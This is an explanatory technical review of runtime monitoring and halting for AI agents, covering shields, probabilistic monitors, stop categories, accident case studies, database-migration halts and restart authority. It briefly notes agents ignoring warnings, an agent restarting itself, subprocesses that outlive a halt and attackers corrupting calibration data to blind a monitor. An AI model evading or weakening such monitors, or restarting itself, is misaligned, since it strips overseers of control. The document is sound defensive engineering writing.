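*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a Gaussian process model that learns from the shielded agent's experience. The model gives each forecast a mean and a spread, and the spread grows where the model has little data. The shield requires the forecast states to stay safe by a margin of several times this spread. For example, if the model forecasts that a car will stop in 10 m with a spread of 1 m, the shield would require about 14.3 m of clear road to limit the risk to 1 in 100,000.

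On ten simulated tasks, the method had no safety violations once training was complete. On seven of them, it earned or tied for the highest reward among the methods with perfect safety. But violations occurred early in training, while the forecast spreads were still inaccurate. The method learns from its forecast errors but doesn't halt because of them. A mismatch rule might help early in training, since errors several times larger than the forecast spread show that the margins are too small.

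The method also needs a backup controller and a set of invariant states before it starts learning, so the designer must already know something about the system. On the one-legged Hopper, the shield intervened at all 1,000 steps. The robot earned exactly the reward for not falling over, which suggests it stood still throughout. Goodall attributes this to a backup controller that could guarantee safety only in a small region.

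### Recoveries that also serve the task

A backup policy that always stops can trap an agent in front of an obstacle, where it repeatedly proposes to move forward and the shield pushes it back. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed recovery with a planner. When the shield rejects an action, the planner searches for a sequence of five actions that earns as much reward as possible, using the learned policy's estimate of what will follow. The backup policy must be able to recover from every state along the way, and it takes over if the planner finds no such sequence. The agent also learns from the planner's choices, so it proposes fewer unsafe actions later.

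Banerjee and colleagues compared the two shields on 13 simulated tasks. On the eight with moving obstacles, the new shield intervened about 21 times per episode on average, compared with 90 for the original, a reduction of 76%. (These averages come from the results for each task, which don't match the 24.7 and 124.1 given in the paper's text.) The improvement varied widely. In one version of a task with two thick, rotating walls around the goal, interventions fell from 240 to 24 and the average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. In one version of a task with obstacles moving across the agent's path, interventions fell only from 145 to 105.

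Three methods that discourage unsafe behaviour during training, but don't use a shield, failed to achieve a positive average return on any of the tasks with moving obstacles, because the agents learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

When the shield intervened, the planner took an average of 0.4 seconds per step, enough time for a car at 10 m/s to travel 4 m. The paper's code was not optimised, so a faster version is possible. The method also needs a perfect deterministic model. A planner that steers round an obstacle may leave the agent close to danger for longer than one that stops, so model errors could do more harm.

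### Forecasting violations by an agent

A shield checks whether a backup policy could still rescue the system, while the monitor ProbGuard estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe if it carries on as usual. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (*PROBGUARD*, 2026) designed it for agents that run on language models, but it can monitor any agent whose states it can observe.

An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases the next state had the stove on, a probability of 16.8%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the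 next state depend only on the present one.

Suppose that an agent in the kitchen with the stove on has an 80% chance of switching it off, after which the task is safe, and a 20% chance of walking away. Once away, it has a 60% chance of returning and a 40% chance of starting a fire. If K is the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and A is the same probability once the agent is away, then

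```
K = 0.8 + 0.2 × A
A = 0.6 × K
```

The solution is K = 0.91 and A = 0.55. With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard does nothing while the agent is in the kitchen and intervenes when it leaves, before any fire starts. ProbGuard can intervene by halting the agent or by adding a warning to its prompt.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested warnings on a self-driving system, Apollo, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation, but the time it allowed varied greatly:

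| Scenario | Warning at a threshold of 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to stop at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Collision, first scenario | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Collision, second scenario | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| Failure to stop at a red light, one of three scenarios | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |

A warning 0.01 seconds before a violation is useless. A higher threshold gives more time but makes ProbGuard intervene when the risk is lower. The paper reports no false alarms at a threshold that gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning, but the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a higher threshold.

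Another test used a language-model agent on simulated household tasks. Warnings in the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. The strictest halting rule reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings. Halting was probably more effective because agents can ignore warnings.

ProbGuard built each driving model from only 30 recorded runs, far too few for the formal guarantee on the model's probabilities. It also doesn't update its chain while the agent works. If the roads turn icy or a developer replaces the agent's language model, the old probabilities may no longer apply, and ProbGuard may keep reporting that the agent is safe.

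The same Markov chain could supply a surprise score to detect such changes. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible transition, so a transition that never occurred still gets a small probability. If the agent in the kitchen has five possible next states, an unseen one gets 1/189, or about 0.5%. Its surprise score, the negative log-likelihood, is 5.2, compared with 1.8 for turning on the stove. A run of such transitions would suggest that the chain no longer describes the agent. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues did not test this use of the chain.

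### Projecting a tool call's effects

A software monitor can also check the forecast result of a single tool call before it runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that pauses each call and uses rules about the tool to calculate the state that would follow. If the risk in that state is too high, the monitor blocks the call, discards the calculated state and gives the agent feedback so it can try something else. EffectMatch, by contrast, makes the real changes provisionally and inspects them. Calculating the effects also works for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, but the result depends on the rules being right.

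The monitor keeps track of uncertainty because its information about files is often unreliable. Suppose an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B and wants to send the combined file to an outside company. A classifier gives A a 90% chance of containing sensitive data and B a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

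```
0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272
```

The events may not be independent. The tool might fail on the kind of data that A contains, and the probability that the redacted file is sensitive could then be as high as 10%. If the redacted file is never sensitive when B is, the two risks add up to 30%. A monitor that blocks any email with a leak probability of 30% or more would allow this one under the independence assumption and block it under the worst case.

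Calculating the worst case exactly takes too long for complex tasks, because the number of combinations doubles with every additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that can overestimate the worst case but never underestimates it. The monitor may therefore block some harmless calls, but the approximation never causes it to allow a call that exceeds the limit. This guarantee assumes that the classifier's probabilities and the tool's failure rate are accurate, and that an attacker can't change them.

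The mismatch rule can test the monitor's rules about tools. Suppose an update makes the email tool attach every file in the folder, but the monitor's rule is still that it attaches only the named file. The monitor underestimates the risk and allows the call. If the tool returns a list of what it attached, the list won't match the forecast. The first email has already gone, but halting the agent can prevent the next one.

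## What should happen after a halt

A halt stops the agent from choosing its next action, but a machine may still be moving or a program may have work half done, so the system has to act within moments. Someone then has to find the cause, repair any damage and decide whether the agent may run again.

A high surprise score shows that a forecast failed, but not why. The sensor may be broken, the world may have changed, the forecaster may be poor, or the agent may have done the wrong thing. Because the first action after a halt comes before anyone knows the cause, designers have to choose one that is acceptable in all these cases.

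### The first action

No response is safe everywhere. Each one relies on something that the fault may have damaged:

| Response | What it needs to be safe | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the agent's program | Nothing else is waiting for the agent | Other programs get stuck, or a motor keeps following its last command |
| Cutting power | The system is safe without power | A quadcopter falls |
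| Controlled stop | Working brakes and enough time | The vehicle stops too late on ice |
| Holding position | Reliable position readings and a steady energy supply | An arm keeps someone's hand pinned |
| Backup policy | A recoverable state, and sensors that still work | The backup acts on the same false reading |
| Discarding the suspect input | Enough other evidence to act on | The input was right and the forecast was wrong |
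| Rolling back | A saved state, and effects that can be undone | The system loses good work done since the save |
| Calling a person | Someone available, informed and practised, and a safe way to wait | The person gets control too late or misreads the situation |

The best response can depend on what triggered the alarm. A drone whose camera images don't match the forecast shouldn't use that camera to hover in place, but it could descend using its other sensors. If a motor is failing, the camera may be fine and the drone may have to land at once. A designer who keeps separate forecasts for separate sensors can assign a different first action to each.

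### Standard stops for machines, cars and spacecraft

The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories for industrial machines. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brakes under control but leaves the power on, so the motors can hold the machine still. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

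A category 1 stop is gentler than a category 0 stop, but it relies on the motors and their controller for a little longer. If either may be faulty, it is safer to cut the power and let mechanical brakes engage. A category 2 stop relies on them indefinitely, so it doesn't qualify as an emergency stop.

For automated vehicles, the equivalent is the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses this term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A car can reach it by stopping in its lane or by pulling over. Stopping in the lane relies less on the sensors but leaves the car where others may hit it. Pulling over gets the car out of the way, but the car must first cross part of the road while it still has the fault that caused the stop.

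A spacecraft can't stop moving, so it halts by entering safe mode, in which it switches off equipment it doesn't need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. This works because most spacecraft can survive for a long time while doing very little. It would not work during an engine burn that puts the craft into orbit, so engineers often disable safe mode for such burns.

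A software agent could have a safe mode too. The surrounding software would withdraw the agent's permission to change anything, keep essential services running and let the agent read enough to help diagnose the problem.

### When the fallback causes the accident

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in June 1996 because two working computers switched themselves off. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to these computers, the inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software, carried over from Ariane 4, converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the conversion failed.

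The units' specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down 72 milliseconds earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the flight computer, which treated it as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence.

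The failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off, so ignoring it would have done no harm. The board concluded that "the decision to cease the processor operation" finally proved fatal. Restarting the unit in flight was not feasible because it could not easily work out the rocket's orientation again. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for sensors to keep sending their best available data and for software to confine errors, if possible, to the task where they occur.

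The shutdown rule made sense for random hardware faults, which rarely strike both units at once. A failed forecast is often more like Ariane's design error, which both units shared. If a website changes its layout, a backup agent with the same forecaster will mispredict the same page. The flight computer also needed a way to detect that the unit had stopped. A halted agent should send an unmistakable signal to every program that uses its output.

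Cruise explained in a recall notice that, after a collision, its robotaxi software would either pull the car over out of traffic or keep it stationary. The software selected the wrong response in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, after a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which could not stop in time. Autoblog (2023) reports that the car then followed its programming, pulled over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (about 6 metres).

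The car should have stayed where it was. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the defect could appear after the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Pulling over is often right after a minor crash, but it is a new action that needs its own evidence, so the car shouldn't move unless it can establish that nobody is underneath it.

### Handing control to people

Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board, although its automatic systems had correctly detected a fault. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, making the readings unreliable. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system reacted as designed by rejecting the data, disconnecting the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switching to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres.

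When the autopilot disconnected, two startled copilots had to fly the aircraft by hand while the captain was out of the cockpit. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither had trained to hand-fly the jet at high altitude or to fly with unreliable airspeed readings. Neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Less than a minute after the disconnection, their inputs had taken the aircraft outside its safe limits. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but they did not recover the aircraft.

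On Air France Flight 447, rejecting the false readings was reasonable, but the fallback depended on skills the pilots had never practised. The French investigators' 25 recommendations included better training and cockpit design, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash*. The operator of a software agent may face a milder version of this problem. After watching the agent work smoothly for months, the operator may not know how to finish the job without it.

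People can also become a bottleneck when many agents need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of requests delayed responses, which added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

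Such a queue can grow quickly even when the team has four times the capacity it normally needs. Suppose ten people can each answer two requests a minute, and the fleet normally sends five a minute. If a power cut raises the rate to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park. It also began giving the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That removes the need for many of the requests, but only during power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that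 the cars would cope with an earthquake. Operators of any large fleet should plan for events that halt many agents at once, and each agent needs a way to wait that doesn't make things worse.

### Continuing without the suspect input

An agent can sometimes reject a bad reading and carry on. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this in their study of noisy sensors. When an agent has several sensors, their method searches for the combination that causes the least Bayesian surprise, and the agent chooses its next action from those readings alone. They removed sensors at random during training so that the agent could work with any combination.

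In driving simulator tests, noise, glare, jitter or delay corrupted up to five sensors. An ordinary agent's score often fell to zero or below, while the score of an agent that could drop sensors fell much less. At least one sensor was always intact, so the tests don't show what happens when all of them fail.

Choosing the least surprising sensors is risky when the forecast is wrong. Suppose a road has flooded. The front camera shows water, but the satellite position and the map still fit the forecast of a dry road. The method might discard the camera, the only sensor that shows the danger. Zollicoffer and colleagues corrupted the sensors but did not add new dangers to the environment, so this weakness would not have appeared in their results.

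An agent with a single camera has no other camera to switch to, so the method checks how well the world model can reconstruct each image without using the history. If the error is five standard deviations from its normal average, the agent ignores the image and acts on the model's own prediction of the current state. That prediction gradually drifts from reality, so the agent realigns its internal state when it next accepts an image. On a simulated four-lane road, this method scored highest under every type of corruption. For all the methods tested, corrupting more of the images did more damage than corrupting each image more severely.

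An agent that ignores its only camera needs a time limit, after which it stops. A car moving at 10 m/s covers 20 metres in two seconds. Its model may predict the car's position well over that distance, but it can't predict a child stepping into the road. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest using the predictions to support a cautious manoeuvre such as pulling over. Their experiments measured how well the agent continued its task, so the cautious manoeuvre is still untested.

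### Finding the cause

Once the system is stable, the operator needs to know which part of the comparison was wrong:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor or tool | An independent source contradicts the observation | Repair it, or continue without it |
| Changed world | Independent sources confirm the observation | Make a new plan, or abandon the task |
| Poor forecast | The action had the effect the user wanted | Correct the forecaster and resume |
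| Wrong action | The action doesn't fit the user's request | Undo the effects and correct the agent |

Evidence of the failure may be lost unless someone saves it. Ariane 5 could send failure data to the ground only from whichever inertial unit failed first, so investigators had to find the second unit among debris spread over about 12 square kilometres, mostly mangrove swamp and savanna, and read its memory. The inquiry board recommended sending more data whenever a component fails.

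After a software agent halts, the surrounding software should save the forecast, the raw observation, the agent's recent actions and a list of running programs where the agent can't edit them. It has to do this before rolling anything back, because a rollback can erase evidence of the mistake.

### What a halted program leaves behind

Halting a software agent in the middle of a database transaction can block other programs. The database may lock the records the agent has changed until the transaction finishes. If the monitor only freezes the agent, the locks remain, and any other program that needs to change those records has to wait. Closing the agent's connection is usually better, because the database then cancels the transaction and releases the locks.

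Some changes take effect even if the transaction never finishes. In the MySQL database system, a command that alters a table's structure generally commits at once, so cancelling the transaction won't reverse it.

An agent may also have started other programs, called subprocesses, that can keep running after it stops. A clean-up script launched in the background, for example, might go on deleting files. A halt therefore has to stop every program the agent has started. This is easier if they all run in one container, an isolated environment that the operator can shut down as a unit. Jobs that the agent started on other computers need a separate stop command.

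A checkpoint is a saved state that the operator can return to. It has to include both the agent's record of its work and the files or data it was changing. If the operator restores only the files, the agent will not redo the work that the restore erased, and if the operator restores only the record, the agent will repeat work it has already done.

Restoring a checkpoint cannot recall an email or reverse a payment that has left the system. The operator can send a correction or ask for a refund, but either is a new action with its own risks. Designers can reduce the problem by holding such actions in a queue until the rest of the task has passed its checks.

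### A halt midway through a database migration

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's 500,000 customer records from an old table to a new one in batches of 1,000. For each batch, it opens a transaction, locks the old records, copies them, deletes the originals, writes the batch number in a progress table and commits. The website looks for customers in both tables during the move. Meanwhile, a subprocess emails each customer whose record has moved.

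For the first 212 batches, the agent forecasts "1,000 copied" and gets that reply. In batch 213, the reply is "940 copied", and the monitor halts the agent before it can delete the originals. At that moment, 212,000 customers are in the new table and 288,000 are in the old one. The unfinished transaction contains 940 provisional copies and holds locks on 1,000 old records. The email program is still running.

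The operator could respond in several ways:

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Freeze the agent | The locks stop 1,000 customers from changing their details, and the emails continue |
| End only the agent's program | The database cancels batch 213 when it notices the lost connection, but the emails may continue |
| Restore last night's backup | All the customers return to the old table, but the shop loses today's changes |
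| Stop the agent and its subprocess, then cancel batch 213 | The 212 finished batches survive, and the move can resume at batch 213 |

The last response is the best, but the order of its steps matters. The surrounding software first blocks new commands from the agent and stops the email program. Next, it lists the 60 missing customers. Other connections normally can't see the 940 provisional copies, so the software has to run this query through the agent's own database connection. The query should have a time limit of a few seconds, because the locks are still in place. The software then cancels the transaction and checks that the two tables contain 500,000 customers between them.

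The list shows that the 60 customers share email addresses with people already in the new table. The new table allows each address only once, and the copy command silently skips duplicates. If the agent had continued, it would have deleted all 1,000 originals and lost the records of those 60 customers. The earlier batches are fine because each copied exactly 1,000 records.

If the monitor had stopped the agent a moment later, after it sent the commit command but before the reply arrived, the agent's record wouldn't show whether the batch had gone through. The progress table would, because the batch number and the copied records are committed in the same transaction. If 213 is in the table, the batch is finished; otherwise, the agent can safely run the whole batch again.

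The emails have no such protection. Up to 212,000 customers have received one, and the email program may have stopped after sending a message but before recording it, so restarting it could send some messages twice. If the shop abandons the new table, it will have to write to all of those customers again. The agent should have kept the emails in a queue until the migration was complete.

### Runs rescued and runs spoiled

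Even an accurate alarm does not guarantee that a halt followed by a correction will help. Vasudev and colleagues tested a highly accurate critic model, and on some tasks it still caused more runs to fail than it rescued.

Suppose an intervention rescues 30% of failing runs and spoils 10% of successful ones. If an agent fails 20 tasks out of 100, the intervention rescues 6 runs and spoils 8, so the agent completes two fewer tasks. If the agent fails 40 tasks, the same intervention rescues 12 runs and spoils 6, so it completes six more. At 25 failures, the expected numbers of rescued and spoiled runs are equal, at 7.5 each.

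Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to measure how often an intervention rescues failures and how often it spoils successes. In their own pilot in a simulated household, the agent failed about 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. At those rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The predicted gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The gains in the full test of 202 tasks were smaller, at about 2 points from undoing the agent's last action and 2.8 from a written warning.

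On question-answering tasks, all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on its way to a correct answer. After one reversal, an agent often abandoned that answer and started an unnecessary search, which set off further interventions. Waiting until after the fifth step reduced the damage but didn't produce a gain.

Better prediction of failures would have helped only a little. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success rates by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have raised them by 7 to 11 points. Repeating a task is practical for answering questions but not for sending payments, and choosing the better result requires a reliable way to judge results.

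### Restarting from scratch

A restart discards the current attempt, so its value depends on how likely a new attempt is to succeed. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give a formula for the change in the success rate:

```
gain = (1 − q) × τ × p − q × φ × (1 − p)
```

Suppose the current attempt would succeed with probability q if left alone, and a fresh attempt would succeed with probability p on the remaining budget. The monitor stops a share τ of failing attempts and a share φ of attempts that would have succeeded. If q is 0.5, τ is 0.9 and φ is 0.1, the monitor is right 90% of the time, and restarting after each halt changes the success rate by 0.5p − 0.05. With the same monitor, restarting therefore lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if the second attempt has no chance of success, and raises it by 35 points if that chance is 80%.

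Jain and Vedam then used recorded runs to estimate the effect of restarting coding agents after a fixed number of steps. Each agent had a budget of 30 calls to its language model and was restarted after 16. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate rose from 82.9% to 85.1%. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it fell from 68.6% to 26.3%, because this model often needed more than 16 calls to finish.

The small gain for Luna came from a single failed attempt at one task, and it disappeared when new tasks were added. Across all 19 tasks, restarting made almost no difference. The restarts happened at set times, not when a monitor triggered them, so the results don't rule out a gain from well-chosen restarts. But they show that a restart rule tuned on one model can make another perform far worse.

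The outcome also depends on what carries over to the new attempt. In a separate experiment, Jain and Vedam cleared an agent's conversation after three invalid replies in a row but kept its edited files. The agent solved none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 without the intervention, and the average cost rose by 57%. Clearing the conversation removed the final error message but left any mistakes in the files.

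### Waiting, or asking for a review

Agents repair many of their errors without help. *When to Intervene?* examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them. They recovered from 55% of errors on desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and from 33% on web tasks, typically within three. A few recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps.

Halting at the first failed forecast would therefore interrupt many agents that were about to correct themselves. It could also prevent them from learning from the correction. Agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but from only 48% of errors of other types. This doesn't prove that the first recovery helped, because the errors may have differed in difficulty.

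Recovery in this study means that the agent got past the error, which is possible even if the error did lasting harm. An agent that types in the wrong field can usually take two more steps safely, but one that has paid the wrong person may not be able to. After an alarm, a designer could let the agent continue for a few steps with read-only access. The agent may find a simple explanation for the surprise in those steps, and if it doesn't, it would stop completely.

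Predicting which errors an agent will repair on its own is difficult. The study's predictor identified 59% to 75% of the errors that agents failed to repair, depending on the model, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. The study did not test whether acting on these warnings improved results.

Reviewing an action before it runs has given more encouraging results. In *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), Sawarni, Xing and colleagues tested agents on simulated customer service tasks. They randomly sent half of the agents' tool calls to a stronger model, which could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. For GPT-5 nano, a small model, review raised the success rate both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The benefit was clear for cancelling orders but uncertain for changing payments.

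Review can help with some types of call even when its average effect is small. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data had almost no effect overall but helped when the agent looked up account details. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing all of GPT-5 nano's time and calculation calls had an uncertain effect of 1.8 points on a 100-point score. For calls that built a timestamp, the gain was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). With so many types of call, a few could look beneficial by chance, and Sawarni and colleagues recommend testing the promising ones again.

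Review probably did better than the critic's warnings because a stronger model can supply a better call, whereas a warning that the run may fail doesn't help the agent choose one. In CURA's experiment, handing flagged runs to a stronger model raised the success rate and ending them lowered it, which fits this explanation. The advantage of review may shrink when the agent is already one of the strongest models available.

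Success rates also don't measure harm, and preventing harm is much of the reason for halting. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring it in 1,000 simulated trials. It tested a separate layer of software between a robot's agent and its actions, with monitoring, rollback and a way for people to take over. When conditions drifted during a task, the layer reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22%, and 91% of recoveries succeeded without breaking the rules. The remaining 22% shows that recovery procedures are of little use when the monitor misses the problem.

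### Who may restart the agent

The agent must not be able to restart itself, or the halt is only a pause. Restarting should require permission from a person or system whose credentials the agent can't use. After a failed search, the user can give permission with one click. If the agent could harm other people, the person who decides should not be someone who loses money while it is stopped.

Cruise needed more than its own approval to return its driverless cars to California's roads. Shepardson reports for Reuters that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the cars off the roads, after which the company suspended operations nationwide. Cruise updated the software on its supervised test cars first and said it would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), supervised operations restarted on 14 May 2024, more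 than six months after the suspension.

If a failure was rare, a period without a repeat after the restart is weak evidence that it has been fixed. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports the company's estimate that its unrepaired cars might have had another collision that risked serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To be 95% confident from driving alone that the rate was below one in 10 million miles, Cruise would have needed about 30 million miles without such a collision, or about 300 million for a rate below one in 100 million.

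Most of the evidence therefore has to come from tests that recreate the failure. The Ariane board found that a ground test using simulated acceleration data from Ariane 5's flight path would have exposed the fault before launch. It recommended complete simulations before every mission, with as much real equipment as possible, and reviews that included people from outside the project.

In the migration example, the operator should first reproduce the 60 skipped records in a copy of the database. The corrected command should stop with an error when it finds a duplicate, and the agent should pass tests based on older known faults. Before the real migration resumes, someone has to decide what to do with customers who share an address, because the agent can't infer the shop's policy from the data. The first new batch could contain ten records, and a person could check the result before the agent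 returns to batches of 1,000.

If nobody can explain the halt, the agent may still be able to do part of its job. The operator could restrict it to reading data or to actions that have a tested way to undo them. Restarting it unchanged because the alarm has stopped would repeat the conditions that caused the halt, and the alarm may have stopped only because the agent isn't doing anything.

### Keeping surprising data out of the normal model

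After a halt, developers may want to train the forecaster on the observations it failed to predict, so that similar ones don't trigger another halt. If the halt was correct, this trains the forecaster to predict the fault. A forecaster trained on enough accidental mass deletions would predict "12,000 removed" after the faulty command, so the next deletion wouldn't trigger a halt.

Recalibrating the threshold has a similar effect. The delivery robot's forecasts were off by an average of 0.3 cm per move in normal operation and 1.35 cm when its wheel slipped. If a fifth of the moves in the new calibration data come from runs with a slipping wheel, the average error rises to 0.51 cm. That is just above the CUSUM allowance of 0.5 cm, so the designer might raise the allowance to 1 cm. Each slipping move would then add 0.35 to the sum instead of 0.85, and the alarm would come at the ninth slipping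 move instead of the fourth. Smaller slips might never trigger it.

An operator who clears halts in a hurry will label some real faults as false alarms. If the system adds every dismissed halt to its normal data, each mistake makes the next fault harder to detect. An attacker could cause the same problem on purpose by corrupting the calibration runs.

The forecaster has to learn from some surprises, because tools and websites change often. If a deletion tool starts reporting kilobytes instead of files, for example, the developer can add the new replies to the normal data once someone has checked the disk and confirmed that the deletions were correct. Confirmed faults should be added to the known faults used to test each update. Unexplained runs should stay out of the normal data until someone finds the cause.
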